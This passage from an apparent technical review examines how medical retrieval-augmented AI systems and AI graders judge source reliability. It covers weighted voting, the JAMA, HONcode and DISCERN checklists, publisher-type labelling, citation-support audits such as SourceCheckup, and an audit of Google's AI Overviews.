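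Ranking documents by type can't settle a conflict between two documents of the same type. The 2016 and 2022 versions of the US aspirin guideline would presumably get the same level, and so would the conflicting leaflets on warfarin. A document's type is also only a rough guide to its quality. A GRADE panel lowers the rating of a badly run trial, but a level based on type alone puts that trial level with a good one. *META-RAG* (2025) comes closer to a panel's method by ranking evidence on whether it is reliable, is consistent with other studies and applies to the patient.

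In *Med-R³*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built the ranking into training instead. Their model earned a higher reward for retrieving documents with stronger evidence, rated on a six-level scale. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, assigned the levels, so the new model would have learned any systematic mistakes DeepSeek-V3 made in judging evidence.

### Choosing where to search

Another approach is to choose which collections to search for each question before retrieving any passages. Chen and colleagues call this source planning and trained a small model to do it with MedOmniKB, their library of five sources.

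For each training question, a large model wrote six queries for every source, then judged whether the documents each query found supported the known correct answer. The plan for that question included up to three successful queries per source and left out any source that had none, which is how the small model learned to skip sources. The small model trained first on these plans and then on pairs of good and bad plans, so that it would favour the good ones.

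A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9% on eight tests with the trained planner, compared with 62.7% when the system searched with the original question. The best untrained method, which used a planner ten times as large, reached 67.1%.

Planning can prevent some conflicts by keeping treatment questions away from collections that rarely answer them, but it does not settle conflicts between the retrieved passages. A query counted as successful if its results supported the right answer, even if they also included a passage that contradicted it. The training also needs questions with known answers, which are scarce in areas where experts disagree.

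### Weighting sources by reliability

If a developer knows how often each source is right, the system can query each one separately and take a vote weighted by accuracy. Suppose a patient asks whether to take a warfarin tablet this morning that they missed yesterday. A guideline that is right 95% of the time advises against it, and several web pages that are right 70% of the time recommend it. The weights determine how many pages it would take to outvote the guideline.

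Start by treating yes and no as equally likely. If a source is right with probability p, its answer multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by p/(1 − p). For the guideline that is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and for each page it is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. When sources are independent, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source gets a weight that the system can simply add up:

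weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The guideline's weight is 2.94 and each page's is 0.85. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because its answer carries no information.

| Pages that disagree with the guideline (2.94) | Their combined weight | Answer that wins |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent pages | 2.54 | The guideline's, with a 60% chance of being right |
| Four independent pages | 3.39 | The pages', with a 61% chance of being right |
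| Four pages that copied one text | 0.85 | The guideline's, with an 89% chance of being right |

The first two results are close to even odds, and a good system would tell the patient so. In the last row, the copies count as one source because they all repeat one author's judgement. If that author was wrong, all four pages are wrong.

Copying can be hard to see. Two differently worded pages may rely on the same trial, and so may a guideline and a review article.

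Hwang and colleagues use a simpler weight in a system called RA-RAG. When there are two possible answers, the weight is 2p − 1, which gives the guideline 0.90 and each page 0.40. Three pages then total 1.20 and outvote the guideline, whereas the guideline would win under the logarithmic rule. The choice of formula can therefore change the answer even when the reliability figures are the same.

In RA-RAG, the model answers from one source at a time, and the software discards answers that the source's documents don't support. It then groups answers with the same meaning and adds up their weights. In one test question about when a television series would return, two unreliable sources gave November 2018 and one reliable source gave November 2017. The weighted vote correctly chose 2017, whereas a simple majority vote chose 2018.

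Choosing sources by reliability worked better when they also had to be relevant. With 1,000 sources, accuracy was 68.9% using the four most reliable and 76.8% using the four most reliable that had relevant information.

A vote also assumes that only one answer is right, but national guidelines can differ, as they do on high blood pressure. *ConflictRAG* classifies conflicts as factual, temporal or opinion-based before the model answers. A system could then use the newer document for a temporal conflict and report both sides of a difference of opinion.

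### Where the reliability figures come from

The probabilities are the weakest part of this method. If the guideline in the example were right 90% of the time instead of 95%, its weight would fall to 2.20 and three pages would together outweigh it. The result changes at about 93%. Checking 200 of a source's answers and finding 95% of them right would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, too wide to establish whether the guideline's accuracy is above 93%.

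Having physicians check hundreds of answers from every source would be slow and expensive. RA-RAG avoids this by comparing the sources with one another. It gives the sources equal weight at first, takes a vote among them on a set of test questions, and scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer. It then uses those scores as the new weights and repeats the vote until the weights stabilize.

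Hwang's team tried this method on two politicians and a social media account that posts news. It estimated that their claims were true 18%, 54% and 66% of the time, compared with 17%, 61% and 74% according to fact-checkers. News coverage made those claims easy to check. The researchers acknowledge that specialised topics have fewer references to compare, and much of medicine is specialised. If most pages on a rare disease repeat the same mistake, an accurate page will look unreliable.

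A single weight per source also doesn't reflect differences between topics. A weight based on Wikipedia's ordinary drug articles, for example, would be far too high for its pages on cancer drugs. Weights go out of date too, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable source can suddenly start publishing false material. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism would have kept its old weight after the rewrite.

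## How people and AI graders rate a source as reliable

Few developers can measure how often each source is right. Most researchers instead judge a source by features that are quicker to check, such as a named author, a recent date or the type of organisation that published it. Several of the instruments they use were designed in the 1990s to help people read health leaflets and websites.

### The JAMA criteria

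Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio proposed the best-known checklist in 1997 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. By then anyone could publish a health page, and readers often couldn't tell who had written it or paid for it. The checklist has four items:

- Authorship: the page names its authors and gives their affiliations and credentials.
- Attribution: it lists references for its content, along with copyright information.
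- Disclosure: it states who owns the site and any sponsorship, advertising, funding or conflicts of interest.
- Currency: it shows when the content was posted and updated.

A grader gives a page one point for each checklist item it meets, so scores range from 0 to 4. Scoring takes a few minutes and requires no medical knowledge, which helps explain why researchers still use the checklist on pages that chatbots cite.

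A program can also do the scoring if each item is turned into something it can detect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to score the pages that Google returned for 3,611 health questions, including both the pages cited in its AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above the search results) and the first five ordinary results. A page passed on attribution if it had a reference heading, a numbered citation link or two different external links in the text. It passed on disclosure if it had a link to a named policy or a sentence of at least six words containing a disclosure phrase. It passed on currency if it had any visible date.

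For authorship, the program looked for a credentialed author or medical reviewer. Pages without a named author still passed if they came from one of the 476 organisations linked to by MedlinePlus, the National Library of Medicine's health site for the public. The team reasoned that these organisations take editorial responsibility for their pages. The exception is reasonable, since many government pages don't name an author or reviewer, but it makes the score depend partly on who published the page.

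The program also failed every page it received as plain text or a PDF on attribution, because these pages lacked the headings and links it looked for. They made up about 16% of the pages. Many clinical guidelines are PDFs, so a guideline with 200 references could score the same on this item as a page with none.

To check the program, three people divided up 29 pages and scored each on six items, the four from JAMA and two from another code. The program matched them on 84% of the 174 judgements, with a kappa of 0.68. It would probably do less well on other pages, because the team had adjusted the program's rules using the same 29. Only one person scored each page, so the check didn't measure how often two people would agree.

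With this scoring, the pages that AI Overviews cited did slightly worse than ordinary results on four of the six items. On disclosure, for example, 32% of the cited pages passed, compared with 35% of the ordinary results.

### HONcode and the end of its certificates

The second code that Agnoli's team used came from Health On the Net (HON), a Swiss foundation that started in Geneva in 1995. HON certified health websites that followed its code of conduct, HONcode, and certified sites could display a seal. The code has eight principles:

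- Authority: qualified professionals give the advice, or the site states clearly that they do not.
- Complementarity: the information supports the patient's relationship with a doctor and does not replace it.
- Privacy: the site keeps visitors' data confidential.
- Attribution: it gives sources and dates.
- Justifiability: it backs up claims about treatments with balanced evidence.
- Transparency: it gives contact details.
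- Financial disclosure: it names its funders.
- Advertising policy: it separates advertising from editorial content.

Unlike the JAMA checklist, the scheme had an outside body that reviewed sites and could refuse them a certificate, which took money and staff. Cherian (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*, quotes a notice on HON's website announcing that it would close permanently on 15 December 2022. In another post on the same forum, Najeeb Al-Shorbaji, formerly of the World Health Organization, recalled that the foundation's director had warned over a year earlier that it might close for lack of funding.

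Some sites still refer to the code. On its *HON Affiliation* page, the Australasian Menopause Society discloses the closure, says it was accredited for 17 years, offers its last certificate for download and commits to the same principles. But a seal on any site today shows at most that the site met the code in 2022, and nobody now checks whether it still does.

Researchers now apply the code themselves, but usually only some of its principles. Agnoli's team kept authority and complementarity. They dropped attribution because it duplicated the JAMA item, and justifiability because they couldn't score it reliably. Justifiability comes closest to testing whether a claim is true. Without it, the team was left with principles that a program can check from the surface of a page.

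On complementarity, the program and the human graders agreed on 86% of the pages, but kappa was only 0.26. Most of the pages had a sentence advising readers to consult a doctor, so they would have agreed on about 81% by chance.

### DISCERN

DISCERN is a questionnaire that helps patients judge a leaflet or web page about treatment choices. According to *DISCERN* (1999), the paper that introduced it, an expert panel drew up the criteria from a random sample of information on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome. The panel chose these conditions because the strength of the evidence on them varied.

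The University of Oxford's *Quick reference guide to the DISCERN criteria* lists 15 things that a good publication does. The first eight concern whether the publication is reliable:

1. It has explicit aims.
2. It achieves them.
3. It is relevant to its readers.
4. It makes its sources clear.
5. It makes the date of its information clear.
6. It is balanced and unbiased.
7. It lists further sources of information.
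8. It refers to areas of uncertainty.

The other seven cover whether the publication describes how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, what would happen without treatment, and the effects on quality of life. They also cover whether it makes clear that there may be more than one treatment choice and supports a shared decision with a doctor.

A reader using DISCERN scores each question from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), ending with question 16, an overall rating on the same scale. Under the University of Oxford's instructions, readers can skip a question that doesn't apply, but they cannot use single questions or groups of questions separately. A study that uses only the source and date questions is therefore not using DISCERN.

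This questionnaire is a much better test of a treatment page than the JAMA items. A page that praises one operation and leaves out its risks and the alternatives would lose points on at least three questions. But many warfarin questions, like the one about a missed dose, involve no choice between treatments, so about half of the questionnaire would not apply to pages that answer them. None of its 15 questions requires a reader to check a claim against the evidence, which a patient usually couldn't do.

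### Google's instructions to its raters

Google pays about 16,000 people to rate its search results, according to *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on the search-marketing blog TheGuideX. The raters' instructions, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), call for medical results to be "high quality, authoritative, and trustworthy". The blog post reports that this version, from September 2025, was still in force in April 2026.

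Google's raters first work out what a page is for. They then consider the quality of its main content, the reputation of the site and its authors, and E-E-A-T (experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust). They rate the page from Lowest to Highest and use a separate scale for how well a result meets the searcher's needs.

Google classes health as a "Your Money or Your Life" topic, one where bad information can do serious harm. SEO Site Checkup quotes a passage of Google's guidelines that places these topics on a spectrum, with the most scrutiny for the clearest cases. Google gives a medical institution's health site, with content from doctors, as an example of a site with high expertise and trust.

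Raters can look up a clinic's reputation, which a program that reads only the page cannot do. Their job is not to check whether the medical claims are correct, though. To rate page quality, they need experience as ordinary web users, thorough knowledge of the guidelines, and practice, but not medical training.

Google uses these ratings to measure how well its search works and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Raters often compare two sets of results side by side, one of them from the current version of the search engine. No single rating moves a page up or down, because people could never rate every page on the web. A medical AI system can't look up a page's Google rating, and a high-ranking page has not necessarily passed a rater's inspection.

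The guidelines are unusual in explicitly covering AI-written text. They describe generative AI as a potentially helpful tool that people can misuse, and raters judge a page by its effort, originality and added value. According to TheGuideX, AI-generated content with no added value gets the Lowest rating. An AI-written page that a doctor has checked and improved could do well.

### Labels by type of publisher

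After HON closed, *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued' (7)* (2023), a post on the forum where Cherian had quoted the notice, argued that only the source of health information guarantees its quality. Many studies of AI citations make the same assumption and label a source by its type of publisher, which is quicker than scoring each page.

The simplest scheme has two labels, such as "professional" and "nonprofessional" in Masanneck's neurology study. Hajjo, Sabbah and Bardaweel (2026), in *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, used "reliable" and "unreliable". Their reliable category covered peer-reviewed articles, clinical guidelines, national health agencies and major academic medical centres. The unreliable category included commercial health media, blogs by charitable foundations, unsourced claims and anything unverifiable.

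Other schemes rank sources in tiers. A typical order puts guidelines at the top, followed by journal articles, hospital and government pages, commercial health sites, personal blogs and finally social media. More tiers allow finer distinctions but leave more room for disagreement, such as over whether a small trial in a journal should rank above a careful government page that summarises fifty trials.

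Jacques and colleagues recorded the sources ChatGPT cited for everyday health questions and sorted their publishers into eight unranked types. When it was unclear whether a site was a commercial health site or a private practice, they used its domain authority, a score from search marketing, and counted sites scoring 45 or lower as practices. As a result, they grouped an urgent care clinic in Denver with Healthline, but not a dentist with a less prominent website.

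A developer can also draw up a list of approved sites and exclude everything else. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, did this for a system that writes marking schemes for medical answers. They approved ten sources:

- for guidelines and public health, the CDC, the World Health Organization, NICE and the Merck Manuals;
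- for medicines, Drugs.com and the British National Formulary;
- for patient education, the Mayo Clinic, the Cleveland Clinic and the NHS;
- for research, PubMed.

The table shows how four of these schemes treat the sources that are hardest to classify. "Unclear" means the published categories don't show where a source belongs, so the labeller has to decide.

| Source | Masanneck and colleagues | Hajjo and colleagues | Jacques and colleagues | Chen, Maiga and colleagues |
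|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Probably nonprofessional | Unclear | Established institution | Excluded |
| Preprint | Unclear | Unclear | No category of its own | Approved if in PubMed |
| Hospital page | Unclear | Reliable if from a major academic centre | Established institution | Mayo Clinic, Cleveland Clinic and NHS only |
| Commercial health publisher | Nonprofessional | Unreliable | Outside the established institutions | Drugs.com and the Merck Manuals approved, others excluded |
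| Synthetic text | Depends on the publisher | Depends on the publisher | Depends on the publisher | Approved on any listed site |

Ratings conflict, for example, on the Merck Manuals, which a drug company publishes and doctors have used for over a century. Chen and Maiga's team put them in the same group as the CDC and NICE. Jacques's team put the MSD Manuals, as they are called outside North America, in the same group as Listerine. Each choice has some basis, since the first reflects how the manuals are edited and the second reflects who owns them.

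The schemes differ even more on Wikipedia, which Jacques's team counted as an established institution and Chen and Maiga's team left off their list. Two studies of the same chatbot could therefore report quite different shares of good sources from the same links.

No scheme in the table has a label for synthetic text, so raters judge it by who publishes it. Labelling it separately would require detecting it, which is hard. Jacques's team ran a commercial AI detector over the 615 cited pages. It classified about half of them, and labelled 22.6% of those as AI-written. This is about ten times the share that *Synthetic Sources?* found for ChatGPT. The samples differed, but such a wide gap suggests that a detector's result is a poor basis for rejecting a page.

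### How a clinic's blog can beat a guideline

The checklists can lead to wrong ratings. Suppose a patient with a painful knee wants to know whether stem cell injections would help, and a search returns three pages. The first is a page of recommendations from a national guideline agency, and the agency lists the references and the panel members' interests in separate documents. The second is a Wikipedia article. The third is a blog post from a private clinic that sells the injections. The post is signed and dated, links to five favourable studies, and ends with a note that the author owns the clinic.

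| JAMA item | Guideline page | Wikipedia article | Clinic's blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | 0 (no named person) | 0 (usernames, no credentials) | 1 (a named doctor) |
| Attribution | 0 (references elsewhere) | 1 (numbered references) | 1 (five linked studies) |
| Disclosure | 0 (interests listed elsewhere) | 0 (nothing on its editors' interests) | 1 (the author owns the clinic) |
| Currency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
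| Total | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The blog post gets full marks although it is the only page written to sell the treatment. One of its points is for admitting that its author profits, because graders give a point on that item for disclosing a conflict of interest and deduct nothing for having one.

Agnoli's rules narrow the gap between the guideline page and the blog post. The guideline page passes on authorship if its agency is on the MedlinePlus list, and on disclosure if it links to a named policy. Passing both brings its score to three, still below the blog post's four. To meet the two HONcode items, the blog post needs only a qualified author and a line advising readers to see their own doctor. The guideline page is written for doctors, so there is no reason to include that line.

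Other instruments would do better. The blog post would lose points on DISCERN for leaving out the risks and the alternatives, though a skilled copywriter could add a paragraph on each. Hajjo's rule would label the guideline reliable and the blog post unreliable based only on their publishers, even if the blog post were right and the guideline ten years out of date.

Figures from Jacques's audit show that the example is plausible. Among the pages that ChatGPT cited, 19% of those from private practices listed references, compared with 13% of those from hospitals. The practices' pages also had the most recent dates, so private practices did better than hospitals on two of the four JAMA items.

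Defenders can fairly reply that the checklists measure transparency and that their designers never claimed to measure truth. The title of the 1997 JAMA article ends with the warning "let the reader and viewer beware". A disclaimer in the University of Oxford's *DISCERN* (1997) describes it as a general educational tool, designed mainly to help patients and their carers choose and use written information as part of good healthcare. A patient who learns from the blog post that its author owns the clinic can discount the advice, which is the purpose of disclosure.

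The reply is right about the instruments but doesn't cover how researchers and developers now use them. When a program adds up the points, nobody discounts a source for what it discloses, so a disclosure that would make a careful reader cautious only raises the total. Researchers also often report the total as "source quality", which suggests more than transparency. Showing whether pages with higher totals lead to more accurate answers would take separate evidence.

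Signs of transparency have also become easier to fake. In 1997 a byline, a reference list and a review date took some effort, but a language model can now produce all three in seconds. Even the hoax preprints on bixonimania had named authors, dates and a funder, so a program that checks for these features would have given them points.

### AI graders and the breast cancer study

An AI grader is a language model that judges something, such as a page, a reference or an answer, according to written instructions. In the simplest case, it replaces a person filling in a form. Jacques's team, for example, defined each page feature and had Claude use the definitions to record these features for the cited pages. The researchers filled in what Claude could not extract.

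Hajjo and colleagues tested whether models apply a reliability label the way experts do. They asked ChatGPT-4.0 and DeepSeek-V3 ten common questions about breast cancer, six times each, and collected the references, 45 from ChatGPT and 268 from DeepSeek. Three experts and both models then labelled every reference reliable or unreliable under the rule described above.

The experts agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more graders by averaging over every pair. All three experts gave the same label to 40 of ChatGPT's 45 references. On each of the other five, two experts agreed, which is one of the three possible pairs. The average agreement between pairs was (40 + 5/3) / 45, or 92.6%. The experts called about 64% of the references reliable, so two graders labelling at random in that proportion would agree 0.64² + 0.36² = 53.9% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.926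 − 0.539) / 0.461, or 0.84, which matches the published figure. For DeepSeek's references, kappa was 0.94.

The models matched the experts' majority less closely, as the table shows.

| Grader | Kappa on ChatGPT's 45 references | Kappa on DeepSeek's 268 references |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts with each other (Fleiss) | 0.842 | 0.935 |
| ChatGPT-4.0 with the experts' majority (Cohen) | 0.665 | 0.600 |
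| DeepSeek-V3 with the experts' majority (Cohen) | 0.800 | 0.782 |

DeepSeek's ratings were closer to the experts' on both sets of references, including the one ChatGPT had chosen. Most of the remaining disagreements were about pages from advocacy organisations, news posts by institutions and incomplete references, and few were about ordinary journal articles.

The experts' high agreement is unsurprising, because all three co-wrote the study and their rule depends mostly on who published the reference. Someone who knows the rule can label a journal article without opening it. The kappa shows that experts apply this rule consistently, which is useful for a study that counts types of source, but it doesn't show that the references were medically right. For example, the Cureus article that cited bixonimania was peer reviewed and would have counted as reliable until its retraction.

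Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Hajjo and colleagues report that all three experts gave different labels to one reference in each set, which is impossible with only two labels. They also report that DeepSeek disagreed with the experts on 32 of its own 268 references, and that the experts judged 82% of the 268 reliable. Those numbers limit kappa to about 0.68, so either the reported kappa of 0.782 or one of the other figures is wrong. This makes DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT on this set less certain. Both models are also old, and newer ones may follow the rule more closely.

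### The system that searches only named sites

Chen and Maiga's team used AI graders in a more elaborate way. Their system doesn't judge sources one by one. The list of ten approved sources settles that before the search begins, and the system then turns what it finds into a marking scheme for answers to one particular question. It works in five steps, with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, doing the writing:

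1. The model reads the question and writes three to five search queries, combining medical terms with approved sites.
2. A search service runs them. The model merges the top five results into a block of evidence, with instructions to record any conflicts between sources and any safety warnings.
3. The model splits the evidence into single facts. Separately, it lists what the person asking left out and what tone would suit them.
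4. From both lists, it writes criteria and gives each a weight between −10 and 10.
5. It compares the criteria with the facts, adds what is missing and removes what the evidence doesn't support.

A second model, GPT-4.1, then reads an answer and returns a yes or no for each criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets:

score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here w is a criterion's weight, and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In one of the team's examples, a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble asks how many more years to expect. An answer earns 10 points for naming warning signs such as chest pain and 8 for asking what kind of heart trouble it is, but loses 4 for a dismissive tone. An answer that does all three scores 14.

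The team compared the system's criteria with those physicians had written for 254 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health. The system's criteria covered 50.2% of the physicians' points, while GPT-4o's criteria, written without a search, covered 40.8%. But only 29% of the system's criteria matched one of the physicians'. The rest may include sensible additions as well as criteria that lower an answer's score for no good reason.

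It is unclear how much the list of approved sites contributed. The comparison methods didn't search at all, so the gain could have come from having any evidence, from the extra steps or from the choice of sites. Measuring the list's effect would require running the same system on the open web.

The list doesn't guarantee consistent evidence either. It includes both the NHS and the Mayo Clinic, which give conflicting advice on a missed warfarin tablet. The model has instructions to record such conflicts, but if the final criteria follow only one source, a correct answer based on the other will lose points. If the system allows every page under PubMed's web address, the search also includes PubMed Central, where the bixonimania article appeared.

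#### How much the verdict depends on the grader

Chen and Maiga's team repeated the comparison with the physicians' criteria using three different models as judges. One method compared was a generic marking scheme with the same six criteria for every question. GPT-4.1 judged that this scheme covered 4.2% of the physicians' criteria, while Llama 3.3 judged that it covered 28.5% of the same criteria. The system came out ahead with every judge, but its lead over the generic scheme ranged from about 13 to 46 percentage points. Rankings from AI graders may therefore be more trustworthy than their scores.

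AI graders also miss small but serious errors. The team had GPT-4.1 introduce one clinically important fault into each of a set of good answers, for example by removing a warning about who should not take a drug. The same model then compared the two versions. Without any marking scheme, it rated the original better in only 18.5% of pairs and rated 78.7% as ties. With the system's criteria, it rated the original better in 38.2% and the rest as ties, so it still missed the fault in more than half of the pairs.

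Language models used as graders often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To counter this, Chen and Maiga's team judged each pair of answers three times in each order and took the majority verdict. This takes six runs per pair and is easy to automate.

Other biases are harder to remove. No one seems to have directly tested whether AI graders of medical sources favour famous names, formal writing or AI-written text, but related experiments suggest that they would. Schuster's models mostly favoured government agencies, research papers misled Zhu's agents more often than social media posts did, and Frisoni's reranker preferred passages that a model had written for the question.

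Under a rule like Hajjo's, graders are meant to prefer well-known publishers, but that preference is a fault when they have been told to judge the text itself. A developer can check for it by showing the grader the same page twice, once under the name of a national health agency and once under the name of an unknown clinic. Rewriting the page in a plainer style, or having a model paraphrase it, would test for the other two biases in the same way. If the verdict changes while the medical content stays the same, the grader is responding to something else.

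## Whether a well-rated source leads to a correct answer

A high rating for a source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The search also has to return the relevant part of the page, the model has to use it, and the statement that cites the page has to match its content. Researchers have measured each of these steps and found many failures at every one.

### How often the cited page supports the statement

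Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references*, introduced SourceCheckup, an automated test of support. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a reference page and writes a question about it. The 2024 pages came from the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
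3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements, and software downloads every page on the list.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with each page and decides whether the page contains the information needed to support it.

Each statement is paired with each source, so an answer with three statements and two sources produces six pairs to check. A statement counts as supported if any page in the answer's list supports it, even if the answer attached a different page to that sentence. The team chose this rule because some models put a footnote after each statement and others listed all their links at the end. The rule is lenient and doesn't penalise an answer for padding its list with irrelevant pages.

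Three doctors also judged 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority on 88% of these, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another. The 88% is not corrected for chance agreement.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers, and sometimes contradicted them. Web search helped, but even with it, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

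Those two figures show that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. In one sample that a doctor checked in 2024, answers had between four and five statements on average. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, only about a fifth of answers that long would have no unsupported statements, but more than half had none. Finding that one citation supports its statement therefore makes it more likely that the rest of the answer is supported, but not by enough to make checking it unnecessary.

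The sources would have passed most rating schemes. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 with web search cited the Mayo Clinic most often, followed by the National Library of Medicine's site and the Cleveland Clinic. About 30% of its statements still lacked support.

SourceCheckup tests whether a cited source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A model can correctly write that alcohol affects warfarin and still fail because the page it cites never mentions alcohol. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and the worst results came from models with no web access, whose links led to a real page only 40% to 70% of the time in 2024. The 30% figure for a model that could search is more useful for judging current products.

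### From the search to the answer

Kim's team had people, instead of a program, follow each required fact from the search through to the answer. They took 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation service and half in the style of the US licensing exam. The expert answers yielded 1,924 must-have statements. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B then answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers.

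Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements on this material. Nine medical students compared the 16 passages returned for each question with its must-have statements and matched each citation to the passage it came from. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the answers were factual and complete. They didn't know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval, and the team removed the reference lists to keep this hidden.

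Only 21.8% of the passages the search returned contained anything the answer needed (28.1% for patients' questions and 15.5% for exam questions). For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. The corpus combined PubMed, StatPearls, textbooks, Wikipedia and guidelines from nine organisations, including NICE and the World Health Organization, so most of the irrelevant passages probably came from sources that a grader would rate highly.

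The search supplied fewer of the must-have facts than GPT-4o gave without it. The 16 retrieved passages together contained 40.7% of these facts, and the passages GPT-4o cited contained 30.6%. GPT-4o's answers without any passages covered roughly 60%.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no false statement fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o (from 136 answers to 124) and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Chance may account for part of GPT-4o's drop, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual (Krippendorff's alpha 0.51). Accuracy on 308 exam questions barely changed for GPT-4o, from 71.1% to 70.5%, but fell from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama.

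The table uses the experts' labels to show where the losses came from. It gives the percentage of must-have facts that GPT-4o's answers covered, grouped by what had happened to the evidence for each fact.

| Evidence for the fact | Covered without retrieval | Covered with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 |
| Found by the search but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Not found by the search | 58.1 | 56.4 |

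When given retrieved passages, GPT-4o covered more of the facts whose evidence it had found and cited but fewer of the rest, tending to leave out things it had mentioned without the passages. Llama's coverage fell much more when the search missed the evidence, from 46.7% to 39.4%. A patient with a warfarin question could get a well-cited reply about bleeding risks that leaves out the advice on missed doses it would otherwise have included, because the passages were about bleeding.

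A relevant citation was only weak evidence that a statement was true. When GPT-4o cited a passage with the required information, 97.1% of its statements were factual, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. The gap was wider for Llama (94.0% versus 85.3%). GPT-4o was usually right whatever it cited, presumably because it had learned the answer in training.

#### Filtering and better queries

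Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the two weak points. To improve the search, they used the model's draft answer as the query. To remove irrelevant passages before they reached the main model, they trained a small model on the experts' labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs. If the small model discarded every passage, the main model answered without any.

Nine models answered 2,374 exam-style questions from five sets. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the strongest model first.

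| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filter and better queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |

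Ordinary retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models. The repaired version beat ordinary retrieval every time, but the two strongest models still scored highest without documents. On 1,278 published cases from the JAMA journals, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repairs recovered four of those five points.

The team's explanation, which is also the likely reason for GPT-4's losses on exam sets in 2024, is that strong models already know most of what these corpora contain and that irrelevant passages can still mislead them. Retrieval can still help strong models with information that can't be in their weights, such as a guideline published last week, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records. The tests hardly covered material of that kind.

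Restricting the search to carefully edited sources didn't help either. The two Llama models were less accurate on the JAMA cases when given only textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines, and also when given only Wikipedia. Only the combined corpus improved results on every type of question. A case about an unusual rash, for example, may need a case report that no textbook contains.

Accuracy also improved while the citations remained unreliable. In a check on a small set of JAMA cases, Llama 3.1 8B answered 71.1% correctly with the repaired system and 60.0% with no retrieval, but 36.3% of the passages it cited were still irrelevant.

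### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Agnoli and colleagues measured sources, support and accuracy for the same answers, so they could test whether the three are related. From 16 to 18 September 2026, they sent 3,611 health questions from HealthBench to Google. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of them, and the Overviews that cited sources cited 8.5 on average.

The Overviews cited 44.4% of the first five ordinary search results. Their other sources weren't necessarily obscure, since they could have included the sixth or tenth result. But the mix of sources shifted towards commercial publishers. The Cleveland Clinic made up 8.0% of ordinary results and 4.7% of the Overviews' citations, and the NHS made up 3.1% and 1.5%, while WebMD and Healthline each had a slightly larger share in the Overviews.

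The checklist scores differed much less. The average cited page met 1.93 of the four JAMA items, and the average ordinary result met 1.99. The widest gap was on HONcode's authority principle, which 59% of cited pages and 64% of ordinary results met.

#### Support for the Overviews' statements

Agnoli's team measured support with HallOumi, an open model trained to check whether a document backs up a statement. Their rule was stricter than SourceCheckup's because only the pages Google had attached to a statement could support it. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

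The team could check 12,175 of the 24,060 statements in the Overviews against readable cited pages. HallOumi classified 47.1% of those as supported. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

HallOumi turned out to be too strict. Two people checked 100 statements and judged 67 supported, and HallOumi recognised only 51 of those (76.1%). Of the 33 that people judged unsupported, it wrongly passed three (9.1%). If the true share of supported statements is s, HallOumi will report

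0.761s + 0.091(1 − s)

Setting this equal to the measured 0.471 gives a corrected estimate of s = 56.7%. The confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction rests on 100 statements. Agnoli and colleagues cite an audit of non-medical searches that found only 11% of claims unsupported, but that audit used simpler questions and a different grader.

#### How physicians' criteria become a score

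Each HealthBench question comes with criteria that physicians wrote for it, and an answer earns or loses up to 10 points for each one it meets, as in Chen and Maiga's system. About 30% of the criteria describe what an answer should not contain. One takes off eight points for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed dose. The score is the answer's total divided by the sum of the positive points available.

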